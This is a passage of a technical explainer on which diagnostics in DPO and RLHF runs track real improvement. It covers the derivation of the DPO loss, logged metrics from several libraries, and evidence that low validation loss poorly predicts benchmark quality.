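# Which training diagnostics track progress in direct preference optimisation and in RLHF

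## How DPO and RLHF train a model, and what each run records

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training, in which developers adjust a model that can already continue text fluently toward the responses people prefer. Two methods are widely used. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate network to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), developers skip the scoring network and train the language model directly on human comparisons of responses.

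DPO spread quickly because it needs little compute and is simple to implement. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Zephyr-β (October 2023), Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant. The accompanying RLHF Book *Lecture 6* treats DPO as one of several interchangeable optimisers in a process with many rounds of feedback.

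Every few steps, a DPO or RLHF run logs metrics such as losses, margins, accuracies and scores. Engineers watching a run want to know whether the model's writing is improving. Some metrics help answer that question and others hardly do, depending mostly on what each is computed from.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Both methods start from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 403*, part of the documentation for a commercial training service, the prompt is a request to explain gravity in one sentence. The chosen response describes a force that attracts objects with mass toward each other, and the rejected one reads "Gravity is like magnets but for everything." The labels record which response was preferred, but not by how much.

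To learn from such labels, a trainer needs a rule that connects them to some underlying quality. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

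Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the two rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If they differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so the zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

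The model allows for disagreement between labellers, which is common. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that its trained labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

### RLHF in three steps

The InstructGPT recipe became the standard description of RLHF. In its first step, supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate good responses that contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts. One copy of the resulting model is then trained further. This copy is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for the model as a probability distribution over responses. Another copy, the reference model, stays frozen so that the trainer can measure how far the policy has moved from it.

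The second step produces the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 preference pairs per prompt. Training then fits the Bradley-Terry model to the pairs, with $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

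The loss falls as the reward model scores chosen responses further above rejected ones. The scores have no natural zero, so raw scores from different reward models cannot be compared. OpenAI shifted its scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

Reinforcement learning is the third step. The policy $\pi$ should earn high scores without straying too far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

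$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence) of the policy from the reference model:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the policy favours responses to which the reference model gives little probability. It is an average over the policy's own responses, so a trainer has to generate some to estimate it. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text on which it trained, and without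 the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

Sampling text is a discrete operation, so ordinary gradient descent cannot optimise this objective directly. The usual alternative is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeats the same steps for each batch of prompts. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the trainer subtracts the KL penalty. A separate network, the value model, predicts the reward, and the advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction. The trainer then makes tokens (words or pieces of words) more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It clips the ratio between new and old probabilities to limit how much one batch can change the policy.

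### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF, but without the reinforcement learning loop. Its loss can be derived from that objective in a few lines of algebra, and most of the metrics in a DPO log come directly from that derivation.

Start with the objective for a single prompt and let $r$ be any reward function. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

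$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right]$$

The reward term can move inside the logarithm, since $r/\beta = \log e^{r/\beta}$. The denominator then becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which is the reference model's probability scaled up for responses with a high reward. These products do not sum to one over all responses. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, gives a proper distribution:

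$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The remaining quantity to minimise is $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. The optimal policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

That answer is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly produce. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

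$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same number for both responses and the subtraction removes it. With the intractable sum gone, one can put the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$. What is left of the reward is

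$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

This is the implicit reward: $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability of the response. Fitting the policy to the labels by maximum likelihood then means minimising the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

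The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of the score $r_\phi(x,y)$. The reward margin is the expression inside $\sigma$, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. It gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward puts in the wrong order than to pairs that it already separates well.

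The implicit reward measures only how much more probable a response has become since training began. It leaves out a constant that depends on the prompt, so a higher value on one prompt than on another isn't evidence that the first response is better. At the first step, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693, whatever the data.

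Losses and margins from runs with different values of $\beta$ are not on the same scale, as a worked example in the Thinking Machines tutorial illustrates. Suppose the policy gives a chosen response a log-probability of −2.0 where the reference model gives −2.5, and gives the rejected response −3.0 where the reference model gives −2.5. The log-ratios are +0.5 and −0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.05 and −0.05, the margin is 0.1 and the loss is 0.644. The tutorial adds a second pair and evaluates both at three settings of $\beta$. With the same probabilities each time, the average loss is 0.6624 at $\beta = 0.05$, 0.6327 at 0.1 and 0.4305 at 0.5, and the margin is ten times as large at 0.5 as at 0.05.

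### On-policy and off-policy data

PPO learns from on-policy data, meaning responses that the policy has just generated. Responses from any other source, such as a different model, a human writer or an earlier version of the policy, are off-policy. PPO often makes several updates on one batch before generating the next, so its data becomes slightly off-policy, but the clipping keeps the policy close to the version that generated the batch.

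DPO can use responses from any source. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, both responses come from the reference model, so the data is on-policy at the first step and becomes slightly less so with each update. In practice, people reuse public datasets such as the popular UltraFeedback, which contains responses from a pool of models that includes GPT-4. Lambert notes that for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the chosen responses came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, rather than from the models being trained.

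Training can also fall between online and offline. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, described this range with one number, $s$, the number of updates between each time the trainer copies the current weights into the model that generates responses. Online training has $s = 1$, while offline training, where all the responses exist beforehand, has $s = \infty$. They also ran DPO with $s$ at 5, 10 and 100, which they called semi-online. The source of the data affects how to interpret nearly every metric of a DPO run, because a margin on the policy's own responses measures something different from a margin on text from another source.

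### What counts as progress

For both methods, progress means that the responses the model generates get better. No formula measures this directly, so the common substitute is the win rate, which is how often a judge (a person or another language model) prefers the model's responses to those of a fixed comparison model or to fixed reference texts. In the original DPO experiments, which used a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO.

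Model judges have known biases. Lambert lists a preference for longer answers and for text that resembles the judge's own. The wording of the judge's prompt can also reverse a result. When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO summaries with PPO summaries, people preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them only 47% of the time with a simple prompt, which would make PPO the winner, and 54% with a prompt that also asked which summary was more concise. Changing the judge can have the same effect. On Arena-Hard, a test of instruction following, Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO scored 62.8 and GRPO, a relative of PPO, scored 59.1 with one version of GPT-4 as judge. With GPT-4o as judge, GRPO led by 54.3 to 50.4. Two win rates are comparable only if the judge, its prompt and the opponent are the same.

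Human judges are also an imperfect standard. In the comparison of DPO with PPO, two people agreed on 65% of the summaries, about as often as a person agreed with GPT-4.

Controlled experiments can avoid this noise with a gold reward, a trusted score that stands in for true quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs, always in favour of the response it scored higher. They used these labels to train smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised policies against the smaller models' scores, called proxy rewards. Because they still had the gold model, they could track both scores through a run. This is impossible outside such experiments. In the set-up of *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026),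 the gold reward encodes human preferences and nobody observes it, while the proxy comes from a finite set of comparisons. DPO has no separate proxy model to compare with a gold one, so Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

### What the two logs contain

The table draws on Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* and *PPO Trainer*, documentation pages for the training library TRL that define each metric. It also includes response length, which comes from the PPO logs of another library, verl. Fresh samples are responses that the policy generates during the run.

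| Run | Metric | How the trainer computes it | Fresh samples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Loss | Minus log σ of the reward margin, averaged over pairs | No |
| DPO | Chosen reward | β times the policy's log-probability of the chosen response minus the reference model's | No |
| DPO | Rejected reward | The same for the rejected response | No |
| DPO | Reward margin | Chosen reward minus rejected reward, averaged over pairs | No |
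| DPO | Reward accuracy | Share of pairs with a positive reward margin | No |
| DPO | Log-probabilities | Policy's log-probability of the chosen and of the rejected response, averaged separately | No |
| PPO | Reward score | Reward model's output on the policy's responses, averaged | Yes |
| PPO | KL | Policy's log-probability minus the reference model's, summed over each response's tokens and averaged | Yes |
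| PPO | RLHF reward | Reward score minus β times KL | Yes |
| PPO | Policy loss | Minus the advantage times the clipped ratio of new to old token probabilities | Yes |
| PPO | Value loss | Squared gap between the value model's prediction and the actual return | Yes |
| PPO | Entropy | Minus the log-probability of the sampled tokens, or the spread of the policy's next-token distribution | Yes |
| PPO | Response length | Tokens per response, averaged | Yes |

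The last column is the most important. With a fixed dataset, a DPO run can finish without the model generating any responses, and all of its metrics describe the probabilities of existing text. Online DPO generates new pairs, but the formulas stay the same. As expected, the DPO metrics also don't include KL divergence from the reference model, since estimating it requires samples.

Some metrics in these logs have misleading names. The "reward" in a DPO log is a change in log-probability, while in a PPO log it is a score from a separate network. TRL also records an entropy for DPO, but computes it over the tokens of the dataset's responses rather than the policy's own. A PPO log has a second KL, between successive versions of the policy, which tracks the size of the updates rather than the distance from the reference model.

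A real log shows how small the numbers can be. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide whose example command trains a Llama model of 1 billion parameters with $\beta = 0.1$, prints these values for step 50, about 8% of the way through a run:

`dpo_loss 0.683825, accuracy 0.568627, chosen_reward 0.053621, rejected_reward 0.032152, margin 0.002147, num_pairs 255`

The loss has fallen by less than 0.01 from 0.693. The accuracy means that 145 of the 255 pairs have a positive margin, which is roughly two standard errors above an even split. Both rewards are positive, so on average the chosen and rejected responses are both more probable than under the reference model, with a slightly larger increase for the chosen ones.

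The printed margin, however, is wrong. The chosen reward minus the rejected reward is 0.0215, ten times the printed figure, and only this larger value is consistent with the logged loss. Because the loss is a convex function of the margin, the average loss over a batch can't be lower than the loss at the average margin. That minimum would be 0.692 at a margin of 0.0021, which is higher than the logged loss, but only 0.682 at a margin of 0.0215, which is not. The code most likely multiplied by $\beta$ twice. The same company's tutorial prints margins with $\beta$ applied once, so the error may be limited to one version, but a reader who compared this margin with one from TRL would be off by a factor of ten.

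For PPO, verl's *Quickstart* shows the first logged steps of a run that trains a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on school mathematics problems. At step 0 the mean score is 0.004, the policy loss −0.005, the value loss 14.9 and the mean response length 239 tokens. A rule sets the reward to 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so a score of 0.004 fits one correct answer in a batch of 256. This score is very close to a direct measure of what the training is meant to improve. In RLHF the score would come from a learned reward model, and a rise in it would be weaker evidence of improvement. Even with this exact rule, verl's stated key metric is the score on a separate test set.

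Hugging Face tells users of its PPO trainer that the RLHF reward "should keep going up" if training works as intended. A rising curve rules out problems such as a broken gradient or an unworkable learning rate, and it shows that the policy earns more of the reward it trains on. It doesn't show whether the responses are better. To test that, Hugging Face used GPT-4o mini as a judge in the same documentation, and it preferred the PPO checkpoint's output 64.7% of the time, against 33.0% for the supervised model.

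DPO's logged metrics are less directly tied to the quality of the responses. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that no theoretical guarantee connects a fall in the DPO loss to a rise in expected reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) adds that the loss on held-out pairs is an unreliable signal for when to stop, because it is only a loose proxy for the quality of what the model generates. So a falling loss shows that the optimiser is working, but not necessarily that the model is getting better. A model can also improve while its validation loss gets worse. OpenAI's supervised InstructGPT models began to overfit on validation loss after one epoch, but further epochs improved both their reward scores and their human ratings, and OpenAI trained them for 16.

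## What a falling DPO loss shows

For a single preference pair, the DPO loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the reward margin. The margin is a product, $m = \beta\Delta$, in which $\Delta$ is the gap between two log-ratios:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

Training starts with $\Delta$ at zero and the loss at 0.693. The loss then falls as $\Delta$ grows, by an amount that depends on $\beta$.

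If the gap is 10, the policy's odds of writing the chosen response rather than the rejected one are about 22,000 times the reference model's odds. A small average shift per token can produce this gap, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If both responses have 200 tokens, the average log-probability per token only has to rise by 0.025 for the chosen response and fall by 0.025 for the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on this pair is 0.313. With $\beta = 0.01$, it is 0.644, although the policy, the reference model and the pair are the same. To reach 0.313 at the smaller $\beta$, the gap would have to grow to 100.

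If one run has a larger $\beta$ and a lower loss than another, the lower loss is not evidence that that run's policy is better. Converting the loss from one $\beta$ to another after training does not make the runs comparable, because $\beta$ also affects the strength of the KL penalty, and the two runs will have produced different policies.

The loss also rises more for a negative margin than it falls for a positive margin of the same size. A pair with a margin of +3 has a loss of 0.049, which is 0.64 below the starting value of 0.693, while a pair with a margin of −3 has a loss of 3.049, which is 2.36 above it. If 80% of the pairs have a margin of +1 and the rest have a margin of −3, the average loss is 0.86, well above the starting value, even though the implicit reward orders 80% of the pairs correctly. A few pairs with large negative margins can therefore raise the held-out loss while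 most held-out pairs stay in the right order.

### How the loss can fall while the responses get worse

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, gave a theoretical account of why the loss is an unreliable guide to quality. They asked which evaluations of a model make sense if preference comparisons are the only evidence, and set two requirements. First, if the model and its opponent each have only one possible response, the model's score should rise with the probability that people prefer its response. Second, in the general case, the score should weight each response by how often the model generates it, and should likewise weight prompts and the opponent's responses by how often they occur. They proved that the only evaluations meeting both requirements are win rates, with or without an increasing transformation of the preference probabilities.

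They then defined win rate-correspondence, a property that a training objective has if every improvement in the objective also improves win rate. The DPO loss lacks this property for two separate reasons.

First, the DPO loss is an average over the pairs in the dataset, even if the policy would rarely write those responses. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and everyone prefers A to B and B to C, but the dataset contains only the pair (A, B). The last column of the table gives each response's chance of beating a response drawn from the reference model, counting a tie as half a win.

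| Response | Reference probability | Policy probability | Log-ratio | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.693 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.05 | −2.079 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.75 | +1.322 | 0.1 |

The log-ratio gap between A and B is −0.693 + 2.079 = 1.386. With $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.139, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.626. The policy's win rate against the reference model is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.255, whereas the reference model would score 0.5 against itself. The policy has become much worse despite the lower loss, because most of its probability has moved to a response that the dataset doesn't contain.

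The loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so every policy that makes A four times as likely as B has a loss of 0.626. One such policy gives A a probability of 0.64, B 0.16 and C 0.20, and it wins 59.6% of comparisons. Across all policies with this loss, the win rate ranges from just above 10%, when C has nearly all the probability, to 72%, when C has none.

Sampling the pairs from the starting model doesn't solve the problem. In Zhang and Ranganath's version of the example, the starting model never produces C, so none of the pairs include C as the rejected response. Sampling from the current policy throughout training would help, since C would begin to appear in pairs and be rejected.

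Fresh samples don't remove the second reason, which is that the loss and the win rate measure different things. The loss measures how closely the policy's margins match the frequency with which people prefer one response to another. The win rate depends on how much probability the policy gives to good responses. Zhang and Ranganath constructed a case in which people prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, and the starting model gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. They compared two policies on pairs with one response from the policy and one from the starting model:

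| Policy | A | B | C | Loss at β = 1 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.199 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The second policy is far better, yet its loss is above the starting value of 0.693. Much of that loss comes from pairs of B and C. The policy has cut B's probability 500-fold and only halved C's, so its implicit reward is much higher for C than for B, although most people prefer B. This barely affects the win rate, because the policy produces A 80% of the time. The losses and win rates here are calculated from the stated probabilities. The paper's figures differ, but the order is the same.

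The objective behind DPO also penalises distance from the reference model, so win rate alone is not a full test of the loss. Zhang and Ranganath compared another pair of policies on both measures. The policy with the lower loss (0.59 against 0.64) had a slightly lower win rate (0.69 against 0.70) and a slightly larger KL divergence (0.87 against 0.86). The differences are tiny, but a single case is enough to show that a lower loss guarantees neither a higher win rate nor a smaller divergence.

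These are constructed cases with three responses, and they prove only that the mismatch is possible. DPO still has the same ideal solution as RLHF with a KL penalty, so a policy that minimised the loss over all possible pairs would be good. Zhang and Ranganath offer their argument as an explanation for mismatches between loss and win rate in earlier experiments, including those in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). The argument doesn't predict how often the mismatch occurs in ordinary training.

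### Validation loss in 70 training runs

The most detailed evidence on that comes from *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, October 2026). The team trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters with DPO, varying only $\beta$ and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. All five sizes shared nine configurations, which combined learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ with $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. Further settings at each size brought the total to 70. Every run made one pass through 258,622 preference pairs from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a dataset from the Olmo 3 project, in about 2,031 steps. After training, the team computed the loss on 1,300 held-out pairs.

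They also ran eleven benchmarks on each model. Four were chat benchmarks, in which a language model judges written responses: Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2.0 and an Elo rating, which summarises wins and losses against a pool of other models. The other seven were static benchmarks with fixed answers or rules, such as GSM8K for school mathematics and HellaSwag for common sense. To combine them, the team converted each benchmark to standard deviations from its mean and averaged the results into a score $Z$. They then measured how much one loses by choosing configuration $i$ instead of the best one:

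$$\text{regret}_i = \frac{\max_j Z_j - Z_i}{\max_j Z_j - \min_j Z_j}$$

This normalised regret is 0 for the best configuration and 1 for the worst. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst configurations were roughly 295 Elo points apart, equivalent to the best one winning 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's whole improvement over the supervised model was 176 points, and the worst configurations ended up below that model.

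Choosing the configuration with the lowest validation loss gave a mean regret of 0.50 on the static benchmarks, 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.53 on all eleven. Choosing at random would give 0.5 on average if the scores were spread evenly between the best and the worst, so choosing by loss was about as good as choosing at random. At 0.6 billion parameters, the configuration with the lowest loss was the worst of the ten for chat. Giving the static and chat groups equal weight raised the overall regret from 0.53 to 0.57, so the high regret isn't due to there being more static benchmarks.

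Regret depends on a single choice at each size, so Mahadik and colleagues also compared whole rankings. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Pooled over the five sizes, the correlation between low loss and high scores was 0.10 for static benchmarks, 0.18 for chat and 0.14 for all eleven. The results for each size varied much more:

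| Model size | Low loss and chat benchmarks | Low loss and static benchmarks | Chat benchmarks with each other | Static benchmarks with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.19 | −0.18 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| 1.7B | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| 4B | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| 8B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| 14B | 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.63 | −0.10 |

Each figure is an average over individual benchmarks or pairs of benchmarks. The last column helps explain the weak results for static benchmarks. Those benchmarks rank the configurations very differently, so no single number could track them all. Mahadik and colleagues point out that this is partly to be expected, because the benchmarks test such different abilities. The chat benchmarks rank the configurations more consistently, so differences among them explain less of the loss's weak results there. For models with 1.7 billion parameters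 or more, the loss's correlation with a chat benchmark averages about 0.38, roughly half the average correlation between two chat benchmarks.

The poor result at 0.6 billion parameters deserves less weight than the others. When a second judge model, Gemma 4 31B, rescored the same responses, its ranking of the nine shared configurations correlated with the first judge's at 0.90 or more for every larger size, but at −0.27 for the smallest. Given that disagreement, it isn't surprising that the loss doesn't predict which of the smallest models is better.

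These results might arise because the loss depends on $\beta$ and each grid mixes several values of it. To check, the team ranked learning rates separately within each $\beta$ and then pooled the ranks. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlations with the score on all eleven benchmarks were −0.67, 0.33, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.67, compared with −0.48, 0.37, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.05 over the full grids. Holding $\beta$ fixed turned a useless signal into a fairly good one at 14 billion parameters, but slightly weakened the agreement at 1.7 and 4 billion. The scale of the loss is therefore part of the problem at some sizes, but it can't explain all of it.

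Loss was a somewhat better guide in the same paper's preliminary experiments, where an automated search chose 20 configurations at each model size to minimise validation loss, with $\beta$ allowed to go as high as 1. On static benchmarks, the lowest-loss run had a mean regret of 0.16 and was the best run at 4 and 14 billion parameters. On chat benchmarks, its mean regret was 0.39, and at 1.7 billion parameters it came 16th out of 18. Loss may have been a better guide here because a wider search includes more configurations that fail badly, and these are easier to rule out by their loss.

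The relationship between loss and scores also varied between the two sets of experiments. In the searches, low loss correlated much more strongly with high static scores (0.67 on average) than with high chat scores (0.16), whereas in the grids the correlation was slightly stronger for chat. At 1.7 billion parameters, the correlation between low loss and chat quality was −0.45 in the search but moderately positive in the grid. The searches started from supervised models trained with a different loss, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable. Still, an engineer who found loss informative in one setting would have been misled by it in the other.

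Each configuration in the study ran with one random seed, so some of the differences between configurations may be noise, which would lower every correlation. The grids contain between 10 and 18 configurations. With 10, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 before chance is unlikely to explain it, so the moderate values in the table are weak evidence of a real relationship, and the negative ones are weak evidence of a reversed one. The validation-loss results also come from one model family and one preference dataset. The team ran the nine shared configurations with UltraFeedback at every Qwen3 size, and with three Llama models on the original dataset, but used those runs to study the benchmarks and the choice of settings, not the loss.

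The conclusion about choosing settings is still fairly firm, because the configuration with the lowest loss in the grid was not close to the best at any of the five model sizes. Mahadik and colleagues recommend several chat benchmarks when the aim is good conversation, along with individual static benchmarks to catch losses of ability. The best settings can differ between the two kinds of benchmark. At 4 billion parameters, the best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁷ for chat and five times higher for static benchmarks.

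### Faults that the loss can reveal

The loss is more useful for checking whether a run works at all. Its first value should be 0.693 for any dataset and any $\beta$. A clearly different value means that the policy and the reference model assign different probabilities to the same text. For example, someone may have loaded the wrong reference checkpoint, or the code may format the prompt differently for the two models.

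If the loss then stays at 0.693, the policy isn't learning from the pairs, perhaps because the learning rate is too low or the weights are not updating. But when $\beta$ is small, a curve that looks flat can still reflect a real change in the policy. At $\beta = 0.01$, for example, a loss of 0.68 corresponds to a gap of nearly 3. Divergence is easier to spot. The loss has no upper limit, so updates that are too large can send it far above its starting value, and numerical errors can turn it into NaN.

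A very fast fall is also a warning. In its DPO tutorial, walkinglabs says a healthy loss curve starts near 0.69, declines steadily and then levels off, while a rapid collapse toward zero may mean the model is memorising the pairs. This is because labellers disagree. Suppose that for every pair, 84% of people would favour the same response. Two people would then agree 73% of the time, close to the rate among OpenAI's InstructGPT labellers. On new pairs with one label each, 16% of the labels would go against the majority, so no model could achieve an average loss below a floor of about 0.44. A training loss far below that is possible only if the model has learned the individual labels. The floor is lower for cleaner labels, so it differs between datasets, but comparing the training loss with the loss on held-out pairs can reveal memorisation even when the floor is unknown.

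Some serious errors don't affect how the loss looks. If a script swaps the chosen and rejected columns, the loss starts at 0.693 and falls as smoothly as it would with correct labels, while the policy learns to write the worse responses. The held-out loss also falls if the same script processed the held-out pairs. Reading a few samples from the policy would quickly reveal the mistake.

### Why loss is a better guide in pretraining

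Pretraining loss tracks a model's ability much better than DPO loss does, so engineers who come to DPO from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, may trust the DPO loss too much. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post from November 2026, reports log-perplexity, the average negative log-probability per token on held-out text. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on the company's own code, and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI associates scores below 0.8 with major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. On a smaller scale, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares runs that differ in model size and in how they stretch limited data. The benchmark results of all the runs fall on a single curve when plotted against validation loss.

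Part of the explanation is that pretraining loss uses the probability of the text itself, while the DPO loss uses only the difference between two responses' log-probabilities, relative to a reference model. Probabilities sum to one, so shifting probability to bad continuations makes the real text less likely and raises the pretraining loss. In the example with A, B and C, the DPO loss falls as C takes over, even though minus the log-probability of A rises from 0.92 to 1.61. A pretraining loss would show that rise immediately. Pretraining loss also has no $\beta$ and no reference model, so the losses of two runs with the same tokens and test text are on the same scale.

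A pretraining corpus also covers a huge range of subjects, and predicting all of it well takes many of the abilities that benchmarks test. Preference pairs hold much less information, because each pair of responses comes with only one judgement, often about style as much as substance.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to DPO, because GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's latest models are years of progress apart, whereas the configurations in a DPO grid all start from the same model and differ only in their settings. Pretraining loss is also a less reliable guide when the models are similar. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), every variant with a lower loss than the baseline also had a higher mean accuracy, but the order by loss did not fully match the order by accuracy. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy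 on individual tasks varies considerably from checkpoint to checkpoint, particularly for small models, so benchmarks are a noisy way to test how well any loss tracks performance. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) includes models that had a lower pretraining loss than others but did worse on downstream tasks.

Pretraining loss also does not measure what later training adds. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observed that OpenAI's figure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable through reasoning and other post-training. OpenAI acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step greatly improves its abilities without reducing its perplexity.

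Loss is already a weaker guide to quality in supervised fine-tuning than in pretraining, even though both use the same kind of token-by-token prediction loss. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that validation loss can diverge from the quality of generated text during supervised fine-tuning, as it did for InstructGPT. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an example from models trained to carry out multi-step tasks. Three versions of the training data produced similar held-out loss curves, each with a minimum near step 600. Of the four checkpoints tested on actual tasks, the one at step 600 was best for one version, but for the other two the best was at step 1,396, long after the loss had begun to rise. The form of the DPO loss therefore can't fully explain its weak connection to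 quality. When training moves from general text to a narrow set of examples, even an ordinary prediction loss measures fit to those examples more than the ability to do the task.

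## Reward margins and preference accuracy in DPO

Besides the loss, a DPO run logs the average reward margin and the reward accuracy, which is the share of correctly ordered pairs. All three metrics are computed from the same log-ratios on the same existing text, although a growing margin and rising accuracy look more like progress than a falling loss does. Reward accuracy is also easy to confuse with ranking accuracy, which is a different measure.

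### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

For a single preference pair, let $g$ be the gap between the policy's own log-probabilities, and let $c$ be the reference model's gap in the opposite direction:

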